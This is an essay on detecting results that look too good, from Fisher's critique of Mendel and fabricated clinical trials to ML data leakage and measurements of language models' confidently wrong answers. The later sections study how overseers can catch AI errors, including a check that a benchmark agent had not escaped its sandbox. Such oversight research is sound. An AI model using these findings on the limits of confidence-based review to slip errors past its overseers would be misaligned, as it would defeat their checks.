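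Fisher's other argument is more damaging, because it concerns data that fit a wrong prediction. To tell hybrids from pure-bred plants, Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and called the parent pure if all ten showed the dominant trait. But a hybrid has a 5.6 percent chance (0.75¹⁰) of producing ten such offspring, so the method counts some hybrids as pure. Among 600 plants, Mendel expected 400 hybrids and reported 399, when he should have found about 377. Fisher put the chance of such a lucky error at 1 in 29. A later experiment had the same problem, and the chance of both was 1 in 444. Fisher concluded that most of the data "have been falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations", perhaps by an assistant who knew what Mendel wanted.

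At least 50 papers on the dispute appeared between 1964 and 2007. A few attacked Fisher's statistics, without success. Others looked for an innocent cause, such as an unusual way of forming eggs and pollen that might give peas tidy ratios. A review titled *Mendel* reports that a pea geneticist ruled this out with other breeders' counts published since 1927. Pires and Branco propose that Mendel was unconsciously biased in how he ran his experiments, and their model fits the data without assuming deliberate fraud. The explanation is attractive, but a good fit cannot establish what Mendel did. The book *Ending the Mendel-Fisher Controversy* (2008) dismissed all of Fisher's complaints except the one about how closely the results matched the expected ratios. On that point, according to *Mendel's pea crosses*, the chapter by the statistician Edwards essentially upheld Fisher.

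Nobody disputes the laws themselves, which three botanists rediscovered in 1900. The figures were probably too good and the theory was right anyway.

### Too many successful experiments

Fisher checked whether data fit a theory too closely, but a newer method can test whether too many experiments succeeded. Psychologists usually count an experiment as a success if its result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme no more than 5 percent of the time. An experiment's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result if the effect is real. Power is rarely close to 100 percent, so even sound experiments on a real effect should sometimes fail. In *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) added up the power of a group of studies to get the expected number of successes,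 then compared it with the number reported. They found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large collections of clinical trials. Unpublished failures, flexible analysis and invented data can all cause an excess, and the test does not distinguish between them.

The psychologist Gregory Francis applies a version of this test to single articles. When every experiment in an article succeeded, he estimates each one's chance of success from its reported effect and multiplies the chances together. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* (Francis, Tanzman and Matthews, 2014) gives an example of five experiments with chances of 0.518, 0.482, 0.517, 0.318 and 0.438. The product is 0.018, so honest researchers who reported everything would rarely get five successes out of five. Francis flags any article with a product under 0.1. In simulations, only about one in a hundred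 honestly reported sets of experiments fell below 0.1, because sets that succeed by luck also tend to report large effects, which raise the estimated chances of success.

In *The frequency of excess success for articles in Psychological Science* (2014), Francis examined four years of a leading journal and reported problems in 36 of the 44 articles that had enough experiments and detail to test. In *Science*, the count was 15 of 18 articles.

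One of those 15 articles was by Diederik Stapel, who had invented data. The test flagged his article with a value of 0.075, but twelve of the other flagged articles had lower values, so a reviewer who started with the most suspicious would have reached the one confirmed fraud thirteenth. Francis and colleagues say that a knowledgeable fraudster can make data that pass the test, so it is better at detecting tidied results than invented ones.

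#### What the test does not show

Simonsohn (2014), in *P-curve vs. Excessive Significance Test*, tried the test on data where he already knew the answer. Thirty-six laboratories had repeated an experiment on how people's choices change when a problem describes losses instead of gains, and 31 of them got a significant result. When Simonsohn gave the test only those 31, it returned a probability of 0.03, which correctly implies that some results were missing. But the effect is real and is one of the easiest in psychology to reproduce. He calls the inference pointless because nobody publishes every failure and readers want to learn about the world rather than researchers' habits. A second method, which looks at how small the significant probabilities are, correctly found that the 31 studies contained evidence of an effect.

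In a comment on Etz's *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* (2014), Francis answers such criticism by arguing that knowing a field is biased does not tell a reader which articles to doubt. That seems fair, and it would be a good defence of using the test to trigger a review. It does not justify treating a flagged finding as false, because the test examines how results were reported and provides little evidence about the effect itself.

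The psychologist Richard Morey questioned whether the test is right about the reporting. In *The TES Challenge to Greg Francis*, Morey (2015) simulated a million honest researchers who each repeat an experiment with 50 percent power until it fails once, then publish everything. By the test's calculation, the 31,309 sets that contained five experiments should average 2.5 failures. Each had exactly one, because the first failure ended the set. Francis replied that a theory should rest on all the simulated experiments, half of which failed, and that looking only at sets of five is cherry-picking. Morey answered that the million sets are just repetitions of a simulation, and that a reader who picks up a five-experiment paper has exactly one such set.

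Morey is right about the principle, but the size of the problem depends on the power. Suppose the tester knows the power and examines only sets of four or more experiments. At 50 percent power, only sets of seven or more would fall below Francis's cut-off, and they make up an eighth of the sets examined. At 40 percent power, sets of five or more would fall below it, and they make up 40 percent. Both shares are well short of the 82 percent that Francis found in *Psychological Science*. Morey's researchers also always publish one failure, whereas psychologists who report several experiments in one article typically report none. His stopping rule therefore can't explain most of what Francis found, though it does show that a sequence of experiments need not behave like a handful of coin tosses.

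Critics also objected to how Francis chose his targets. Before the journal surveys, he had published critiques of individual papers, and Simonsohn's *It Does Not Follow* calls these analyses "ironically biased by cherry picking". If a critic tests a hundred honest papers at a 10 percent false-alarm rate and writes up only the alarms, readers will see about ten accusations and none of the papers that passed. A post on the Replication Index blog argues that this selection doesn't change the probability calculated for each paper and only prevents anyone from estimating how common bias is. That is strictly correct, but readers who see only the accusations can't tell which ones are due to chance. Testing every eligible article in a journal avoids this problem. If all 44 articles Francis tested had been honest, a 10 percent false-alarm rate would have produced four or five flags, but he found 36.

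Even then, someone has to decide which experiments and comparisons count. In *Reevaluating excess success in psychological science*, van Boxtel and Koch (2016) say that Francis flagged their own article by mistake because he included experiments and tests that did not belong. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is general, since a small change in which probabilities are multiplied can move the result across the threshold.

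For the group as a whole, the suspicion looks justified. Replication Index's *Francis's Audit of Multiple-Study Articles in Psychological Science in 2009-2012* reanalysed 195 studies from the same 44 articles with a different statistical method and estimated that only 16 percent would succeed if repeated. This is a forecast, and the same method overestimated success in a project that did repeat published psychology experiments, predicting 61 percent when the actual figure was 37 percent.

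The test also works poorly as a filter. Etz summarises simulations by Vandekerckhove and colleagues in which every study came from a biased process. Discarding the studies that the test flagged left the average effect as inflated as before, and a stricter cut-off made the inflation worse. Francis replied that filtering helps when only part of the literature is biased.

### Data too regular to be real

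A lack of ordinary noise has often exposed invented data. In 2012 the University of Amsterdam received a complaint about three papers by the social psychologist Jens Förster. His experiments typically compared three groups, and across some 40 experiments the middle group's average repeatedly fell almost exactly halfway between the other two.

Even a perfectly straight line in the population would not explain sample averages this close to linear. With 20 people in each group, sampling error would typically put the middle group's average about 0.27 standard deviations from the midpoint of the other two. It would fall within 0.05 standard deviations about one time in seven, and would do so in ten experiments in a row about 4 times in a billion. The complaint put the odds of Förster's full set of results at about 1 in 508 quintillion.

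The complainant noticed this pattern before calculating the odds, a fault critics also found in Francis's early work. It hardly matters here, because even if the complainant could have picked any of a million patterns, the odds would still be about 1 in 500 trillion. A cut-off of 1 in 10 would be meaningless after the same correction. The Dutch national board for research integrity concluded in 2014 that someone must have manipulated the data in one of the papers, and the journal retracted it. Förster denied any wrongdoing. He no longer had the original questionnaires, so the case rested on the statistics.

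In two similar cases, described in *Just Post It* (2013), Simonsohn checked suspicious statistics against raw data. In papers by Lawrence Sanna, groups with very different averages had almost identual standard deviations. Standard deviations estimated from samples should vary more than that. With 15 people per group and a true value of 25, an estimate will typically be off by about 5. In papers by Dirk Smeesters, the averages of different groups were too alike. The raw data ruled out innocent explanations, such as reporting errors and odd distributions, and revealed further signs of fabrication. Sanna and Smeesters both resigned from their universities. Simonsohn concluded that journals should require authors to post their data.

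#### Screening trials by their baseline tables

The anaesthetist John Carlisle turned this sort of suspicion into a routine check. Because a randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, the groups should differ slightly in age, weight and other characteristics before treatment starts. If they are much too alike, somebody may have made up the data.

Carlisle's first large target was Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who had published unusually many trials. In *The analysis of 168 randomised controlled trials to test data integrity* (2012), Carlisle reported that 28 of 33 variables had distributions that chance would not explain, with odds beyond 1 in 10³³ for some. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists then investigated 212 of Fujii's papers. It found fabrication in 172, cleared only three, and could not reach a conclusion on the rest.

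Kranke and two colleagues had given an earlier warning in 2000, when they wrote to a journal that Fujii's results were "incredibly nice" and pointed out that many of his papers reported identical rates of headache in every group. Nobody had the job of acting on the warning, and Fujii went on publishing for another decade.

Carlisle later screened 5,087 trials from eight journals. For 43 of those that no journal had retracted, he calculated odds of less than 1 in 10¹⁵ that chance had produced the result. Chance should not produce even one such result among five thousand honest trials, so each case involved some error, though not always in the trial itself. His calculation treated characteristics such as height and weight as independent, although tall people tend to be heavier. Rounding can also make averages look identical. And if a table labels standard errors as standard deviations, ordinary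 differences look impossibly large, because standard errors are much smaller.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* looked into eleven of its own trials after Carlisle flagged them, and most of the discrepancies had minor causes of this kind. But in one, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, staff had not assigned all the participants at random. The journal retracted the paper in 2018 and published a reanalysis, which reached much the same result but stated it more cautiously. With one serious problem in eleven reviews, such flags are worth investigating when a trial influences what millions of people eat, but they would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of fraud.

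### A cancer test that worked on empty data

In machine learning, a result that looks too good often comes from leakage, the use of information in training or testing that would be unavailable in real use. For instance, a model meant to predict next year's wars may have learned from data in which someone filled gaps in the early years with figures from later ones. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), collected cases of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also reanalysed studies of civil war in which complex models appeared to beat older, simpler statistical ones by a wide margin, and found that the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

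Their survey counts papers in which somebody had already found leakage, so it can't show how common leakage is in machine learning generally or how many excellent results were legitimate. But it does make leakage a far more ordinary explanation than fraud for results that look too good.

In the most striking example, *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore and colleagues searched genetic data from thousands of tumours for traces of bacteria and viruses. They reported that each type of cancer had its own microbial signature and that some could be detected in patients' blood, which raised hopes of a simple blood test. Most of their models were between 95 and 100 percent accurate.

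In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious mainly because of the microbes the models relied on. Some had previously been found only in places like deep-sea vents. The most important microbe for identifying one adrenal cancer was Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp.

The reanalysis found two errors. Poore and colleagues had searched for microbes by taking the DNA fragments that did not match the human genome and comparing them with a library of microbial genomes. But the first step had left in millions of human fragments, and many genomes in the library contained mislabelled human DNA, so human fragments were counted as bacteria. In bladder cancer samples, the reported average for *Streptococcus* was about 560,000 fragments per sample, whereas the reanalysis found 36.

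That error explains the bacteria, but the accuracy came from normalisation, which adjusts the counts for differences between laboratories. All 79 samples of the adrenal cancer had a raw count of zero for the shrimp virus. After normalisation, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655, while only 77 of the more than 17,000 other samples had a value that low. A model could identify most cases of this cancer from that number. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* gives a plausible reason: all the samples of some cancers came from a single sequencing centre, so adjusting for the centre also added information about the cancer type to the data.

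Gihawi and colleagues then selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero and ran the original code on the normalised versions of those zeros. Across 32 types of cancer, the resulting models had a median sensitivity of 94 percent and a median specificity of 90 percent, meaning that they typically detected 94 percent of cases and correctly rejected 90 percent of other samples. For 14 types, they did at least as well as the published models. The raw data contained nothing that could distinguish one cancer from another, so these high scores came from a hidden fault in the pipeline.

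Setting aside some samples for testing could not have exposed the fault, because normalisation had marked those samples too. Other scientists reused the data in more than a dozen studies and found further associations, but they did not expose the fault either.

Poore's group defended the work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, which says that an independent set of samples confirmed the conclusions within months, and that papers from laboratories around the world later did too. But *Nature* retracted the article in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. By then, 610 other papers had cited it and it had led to the creation of a company, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed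 science* reports that Rob Knight, the senior author, said the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true. Mendel's case shows that this is possible, but the retracted models are not evidence for it. At least one study that reused the data has also been retracted. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin say that they reran their analysis with an updated method and could not reproduce their results.

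### Surprising AI results that held up

Oversight triggered by perfect scores will also flag real but extraordinary achievements, and AI systems produced several in 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists some from mathematics, including work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000 and asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that they can. An AI agent also proved a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the theory of how connected clusters form in random networks. In some cases, the person instructing the AI had no formal training in mathematics.

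Past experience gave good reason to be deeply suspicious of these claims, since famous problems attract many false proofs and a language model can write a fluent argument for almost anything. But both proofs were written in a form that a computer could check. In a proof language such as Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program verifies each step regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

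Suppose, for illustration, that only one in a thousand claimed solutions to a famous problem is right, and that the checker would accept a wrong one once in a million times. A proof that passes then has a 99.9 percent chance of being right. If the only check is instead a panel of referees who share a blind spot and would miss the error 5 percent of the time, a proof they approve has about a 2 percent chance of being right. Once a proof passes the checker, readers still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the computer file is the theorem they care about, but this takes far less work than checking the proof.

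#### When the answer key was wrong

Physics calculations rarely come with a machine-checkable proof, so the TheoPhysEval result is closer to what an overseer usually faces. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web access, answered 49 of the 50 correctly.

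That score would have triggered many alarms. An overseer who expected an honest system to solve 80 percent of such problems would expect a score of 49 or more out of 50 about once in 5,000 attempts. Of the other four agents tested, one solved 46 and the rest solved between 21 and 34.

Chandra and colleagues had some protection against the obvious explanations. They had turned the answers into numbers that were hard to guess, and as far as they knew, none of the answers was public. They also reran the agents without internet access, and Astra still solved 46. An automated review of that run's logs found no sign of an agent breaking out of its isolated environment.

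The best evidence that the score was genuine came from several more problems that Astra was initially marked as failing. When the organisers went back to the experts who had set them, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. A system copying a leaked key would have had no reason to depart from its wrong answers. By contrast, Fisher's strongest evidence against Mendel was that the data matched a wrong prediction.

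The evidence has limits. Re-examining only the answers marked wrong can raise an agent's score but never lower it, because any mistake the agent shares with the expert still counts as correct. Two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same long number, but Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some experts had used AI tools on their own problems, so the work was not always independent. They also ran each test only once and adjusted the marking for two questions whose wording left a convention open. These points could move the score by a problem or two, which is not enough to make an agent that is weak at physics look strong.

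Distrusting every answer that disagreed with the reference answer would have meant distrusting correct answers to these problems. As AI systems approach or pass the ability of the people who write the tests, a larger share of disagreements will come from errors in the tests.

### Was it the independent check?

An independent check does not distinguish the results that held up from those that did not, because somebody eventually checked nearly all of them. Those checks are how we know which ones held up. Some of the bad results had also already passed checks that looked independent. The cancer models, for example, had been tested on held-out samples and were backed by many follow-up studies.

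A better way to judge a check is by whether the suspected fault would have made it fail. Testing on held-out samples could not reveal the normalisation error, because it affected every sample in the same way. Follow-up studies that reused the same data inherited the error. Feeding in empty data was a strong test, because a sound model would have done no better than guessing. A proof checker is also a strong test, because it rejects a false step however many people find it convincing. Comparing answers with a flawed answer key is a strong test too, provided the overseer finds the flaws afterwards.

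The check must also address whatever is in doubt. Botanists confirmed Mendel's laws in 1900, but that did not make his figures any less suspicious. The reanalysis of the diet trial supported its conclusion even though the randomisation had gone wrong.

Francis's method can treat a successful replication as further grounds for suspicion. After allegations of misconduct against the biologist Marc Hauser, a repeat of one of his monkey experiments succeeded, and people took this as clearing the original article. When Francis and colleagues added the new success to the old ones, the probability they calculated for all the experiments succeeding fell from 0.051 to 0.031. The multiplication is correct, but it treats the repeat as one more result that the author might have selected. If someone commits to a test in advance and will publish the outcome either way, a success should raise confidence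 in the finding.

The two groups also differed in when a check became available. The computer-checkable proof of the Navier–Stokes result came out with the announcement. Fujii's papers circulated for twelve years after the first public warning, and the cancer article for more than three years before the reanalysis appeared. During those years readers had little to go on except the numbers, which impressed most of them.

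Raw data reveal problems sooner, including some that summaries don't show. Carlisle's *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021) covers trials submitted to his journal, which had begun asking for spreadsheets with a row for every patient. He judged that 44 percent of the 153 trials with spreadsheets contained false data, compared with 2 percent of the 373 for which he had only the manuscript. The journal had asked for spreadsheets where it already had concerns, so the two groups differed, and the judgements were his own. Still, the size of the gap suggests that most fabricated trials don't look too good in their published tables, and that a check triggered only by perfect results would miss them.

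## Measurements of confidently wrong answers from language models

The value of an uncertainty trigger depends on what share of a model's errors comes with high confidence. People often confuse this share with how often confident answers are wrong compared with doubtful ones. Confident answers are usually no more likely to be wrong, but a model that is confident nearly all the time can still make most of its errors while confident.

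### Safer answers that contain most of the errors

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) put 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then asked each question again in altered forms, such as with the options reordered or the text translated, and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed.

Of the 20,792 results with an agreement score of at least 0.8, 5.8 percent were wrong. Of the 2,378 with a lower score, 34 percent were wrong, so a low-agreement answer was almost six times as likely to be an error. But the high-agreement group was so much larger that it contained 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60 percent. The two quantities are linked by simple arithmetic:

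share of errors that are confident = share of outputs that are confident × (error rate of confident outputs / error rate of all outputs)

Here that is 0.897 × (5.8 / 8.7), or about 0.60. Each question appears many times under different kinds of alteration, so the count may include a single persistent mistake repeatedly.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found that a newer model made a higher share of its errors at high confidence. They asked six models whether pieces of text contained a particular type of hallucination, such as a factual error or a statement that its source did not support. GPT-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, stated a confidence of at least 0.9 on 88 percent of its decisions, and those decisions included 69 percent of its errors. A reviewer who checked only the decisions below 0.9 would see 12 percent of the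 decisions and 31 percent of the errors, but each of those decisions was about 3.3 times as likely to be wrong as one at 0.9 or above.

The other five were decision models, which choose among preset verdicts and return a probability for each one instead of writing text. One of them, GPT-6-luna, made 47 percent of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above, and the other four made between 10 and 30 percent of theirs at that level. GPT-6-sol reported its own estimate while the decision models returned label probabilities, so part of the difference may come from how each model expresses confidence. Liu and colleagues also used only one prompt per task, and GPT-6-sol might have reported lower confidence with a different one.

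The best case for the ordinary uncertainty trigger comes from a September 2026 audit. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) gave 6,020 multiple-choice questions to JEV, a commercial decision model. JEV got 85.2 percent right on a set about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Setting aside the 40 percent of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest to 97.1 percent, which implies that the answers set aside contained nearly nine in ten of the errors. The same step raised accuracy on a harder cybersecurity set from 63.4 to 78.9 percent.

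In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course asked models difficult questions, repeating each one 50 times, and recorded how often the answers agreed. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, the older model GPT-4.1 reached at least 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of the recorded cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52 percent of all cases, so high agreement was a poor guide to which answers to trust.

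The last column below shows the same calculation for each of these models, using the published figures. It is the error rate of outputs below the cut-off divided by the error rate of outputs above it.

| Model and task | Cut-off | Outputs above cut-off | Errors above cut-off | Relative error rate below cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV, biology questions | 0.9 | 67% | 18% | 9.4 |
| JEV, cybersecurity questions | 0.9 | 28% | 6% | 6.4 |
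| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance questions | 0.8 | 90% | 60% | 5.8 |
| GPT-6-sol, finding hallucinations | 0.9 | 88% | 69% | 3.3 |
| GPT-6-luna, finding hallucinations | 0.9 | 65% | 47% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1, science questions | 0.8 | 77% | 71% | 1.4 |

The last column is above 1 in every row, so an overseer who could review only one group should always choose the doubtful outputs. But an uncertainty trigger set at the cut-off would miss between 6 and 71 percent of the errors. No single figure applies to a new system, and Zhang and colleagues sensibly recommend measuring it on a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new field.

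### When confidence says little or misleads

On some tasks, accuracy does not rise with confidence. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tested whether a small model's confidence could pick out the questions to pass to a larger one. This worked fairly well on a topic-classification benchmark. On a multilingual knowledge benchmark, the small models' most confident answers still had high error rates, and confidence was close to useless for finding the mistakes a larger model would correct. In the biosecurity audit, 8 of JEV's 21 most confident answers about the scientific literature were also wrong, though 21 answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

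Higher confidence can even go with lower accuracy. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested models that can answer directly or write out a chain of reasoning first. In one 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher token probability were more often right when reasoning was switched off, but more often wrong when it was switched on. Such a reversal would justify reviewing the most confident answers first, and an overseer could easily cause one by changing a setting without rechecking the confidence scores.

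On specialised work, language models can often be wrong when they express high confidence, even if their less confident answers are wrong more often. *FirmCORe* (2026), a benchmark on possible collaborations between companies, reports that Qwen3.6-27B labelled 90 percent of its Chinese-language predictions as high-confidence and got 32 percent of those wrong. A prediction counted as correct only if all four of its parts matched. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that wrong answers to legal questions with a stated confidence of at least nine out of ten made up 6.7 percent of all cases for ChatGPT, 15 percent for Perplexity and 31.7 percent for Meta AI.

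Some apparent errors are faults in the answer key, as in TheoPhysEval. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a key that credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when the model had correctly answered eight. Fixing this and similar marking mistakes raised measured accuracy by three to four percentage points and made the models look considerably better calibrated.

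Marking mistakes matter most among high-confidence answers, where real errors are scarce. Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers and only 10 are wrong, but the answer key is wrong on 3 percent of questions. The key would then mark about 30 right answers as wrong, and these would make up about three-quarters of the apparent high-confidence errors.

### Confident misses of rare events

A classifier that looks for rare events can be perfectly calibrated and still make all its errors with high confidence. For example, if 100 of 100,000 computer sessions contain a fault, a detector that gives every session a 99.9 percent chance of being normal matches the actual rate. But it misses all 100 faults, and a trigger based on low confidence would not send any of them to a person.

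Real detectors are far better than this but have a milder form of the same problem. In *Lev-3B*, Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find anomalies in logs, which are records of computer systems' activity. Its probabilities were close to calibrated on the systems it had trained on. On a system left out of training, it confidently missed 2,105 anomalies and confidently raised 84 false alarms. Rescaling all its probabilities by one common factor removed nearly all the confident false alarms but left most of the confident misses.

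Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, found the same imbalance in other log detectors. A detector's average confidence was often above 0.9 on the anomalies it missed, but much lower on its false alarms. An uncertainty trigger would therefore send staff many false alarms and let the missed anomalies through. In one set of tests, accuracy stayed above 99.9 percent as the detector got larger, but average confidence on the few remaining errors rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99. Standard calibration scores barely reflected this rise because they average over all outputs and errors were rare.

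Giving more weight to mistakes on the rare class during training cut average confidence on anomaly errors from 0.996 to 0.718. A trigger that flags answers with confidence below 0.9 would therefore catch many more of these errors.

### Errors on questions a model can answer

Confident errors are less surprising when they come from ignorance, for instance when a model repeats a false fact it has learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) set out to exclude such cases. They tested open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters in three steps, using two collections of general-knowledge questions.

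1. They asked each question directly, once with the model's most likely answer and five times with some randomness, and kept the questions that the model consistently got right.
2. They asked these questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
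3. They collected the new wrong answers and measured certainty in three ways, by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely tokens, and by semantic entropy.

The threshold between certain and uncertain was the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers counted as certain. Methods that withhold uncertain answers let many of these errors through.

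Some questions seem to produce confident mistakes regardless of the wording around them. For one Llama model, about 27 percent of the questions that produced a confident mistake with either wording did so with both, compared with less than 4 percent for random selections of its wrong answers.

The 10 to 40 percent range excludes every question that a model could not answer, so it is not a share of all errors. An answer counted as "certain" if it passed the best dividing line, which for one Mistral model was a probability of only 0.5. The Alice and Bob text calls Alice the smarter student and then has Bob answer, so a model trained to produce plausible continuations may have been imitating a weaker student. This objection applies less to the child version, which also produced errors that counted as certain.

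A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), sorts errors by whether the model can produce the right answer and by whether it is certain. It tests the first distinction by steering, or adjusting a model's internal activity to push it towards correct answers. Steering should help only if the model can produce the right answer. Steering removed as many as 22 percent of the errors on questions that a model had answered correctly before, and fewer than 8 percent of the others, which suggests that the two kinds of error do differ.

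Models gave wrong answers with certainty, despite being able to answer correctly, at rates of 9 to 43 percent. Methods that reduced errors well on average often failed on these cases. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, did better after training on this kind of error, but only by 1 to 5 percent. An overseer should not expect much benefit from examining the same model more closely.

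### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined self-consistent errors strictly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most likely answer to a question, then drew 15 more with some randomness. If the first answer was wrong, they counted the error as self-consistent only if all 15 others had the same meaning as the first, and as inconsistent if even one differed.

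Researchers counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors, so a trigger based on disagreement would catch a smaller fraction of a better model's mistakes.

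*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It tests whether models can tell if one Japanese sentence follows from another when the answer depends on small words like those for "only" and "even". The 8-billion-parameter Swallow model made 262 errors with confidence above 0.95, and the 70-billion-parameter version made 96. The paper measured confidence as the probability from a single answer, so the two findings are compatible, but they don't show that every kind of confident error persists as models grow. More than 60 percent of these errors involved two kinds of sentence pair. An overseer who knew this could send those pairs to review regardless of the model's confidence.

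Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing detectors find each kind of error. They used four models and two sets of questions, and paired each kind of error with the same right answers.

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
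| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on errors that never vary. Its score can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little, which makes them look more suspect than the errors. The drop in the other three methods' scores is more informative because the definition of these errors doesn't guarantee it. The probe still did much better than guessing, so the model's internal activity contains some information about the mistake.

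#### Asking a second model

Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues used this difference by feeding the first model's answer into a second model, training another probe on the second model's internal activity, and combining the two probes' scores. Averaged over the eight tests on self-consistent errors, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86. When they trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

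Some of this gain may come from the second model's knowledge rather than its independence. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked answers from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, the best combination did not use the smaller model's probe. But a 3-billion-parameter checker from another family also helped a little, which is harder to explain by greater knowledge.

The advantage of checking answers with a different model is clearer in current models. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) includes a task in which models click on points in an image. When GPT-6.1 was wrong, a second call to the same model repeated the same wrong point 83 percent of the time, but a call to a different model did so only 39 percent of the time. In one comparison, disagreement between two calls to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its 23 errors, while disagreement with another model caught 14. The gap is large, although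 the sample is small. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a version of this check that takes less computation. It uses only the probability that the second model assigns to the first model's answer, so it needs neither repeated answers nor labeled examples.

A second model's errors are still not independent of the first's. In the finance study, Zhang and colleagues found 159 questions that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both got consistently wrong, when unrelated mistakes would have produced about 45. Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence than one model's agreement with itself, but an overseer who multiplied their error rates together would badly underestimate how often both are wrong.

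### Whether confident errors break under pressure

Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested whether confident errors can be detected by their fragility and found no clear support for the idea. The reasoning was that a small disturbance might change a wrong answer that a model had reached unreliably, while a well-founded right answer would stay the same.

Okutomi asked GPT-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions and had it estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The model got 36 percent of the questions wrong. On 21 percent of all the questions, it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, so about 58 percent of its errors were confident. He then ran 40 of the questions it got confidently wrong and 40 it got confidently right through three open models. For each question, he added slight random noise 40 times to the numbers that represent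 the question inside each model and measured how far the model's internal state moved.

The state moved about equally for questions with confident errors and questions with confident right answers. The averages were 17.1 and 16.8 in a Llama model, and 4.5 for both groups in a Qwen model. Adding more noise or rewriting the questions made no clear difference either.

GPT-4.1-mini made the errors, but outsiders cannot inspect its internal state, so Okutomi measured other models on the same questions. Those models may have answered some of the questions correctly. The sample was also small, with forty questions per group. For the Llama model, the results are compatible with a difference of about half a standard deviation, which could be somewhat useful to a detector.

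The finance results support him more directly, because they concern each model's own mistakes. In 78 percent of the errors with high agreement, the model gave the same wrong answer to every altered version of the question, even though some alterations went far beyond a little noise. JEV's answers to the cybersecurity questions, however, changed with the order of the options in 37 percent of cases. It was wrong on 62 percent of the questions with unstable answers, compared with 21 percent of those with stable answers. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares warn that part of this gap follows automatically from the definition of stability. Altering the question seems to be a decent way to find shaky answers, but an uncertainty trigger would find most of them anyway.

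Okutomi had more success with a change of instructions. When he told GPT-4.1-mini to criticise its own answer and allowed it to decline, confident errors fell from 21 to 6 percent of all questions. But the model then answered only 57 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on those rose only from 64 to 67 percent, so it had not become much better at choosing which questions to answer.

### Why models are confidently wrong

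The best-known explanation comes from OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and persist because of how developers grade models.

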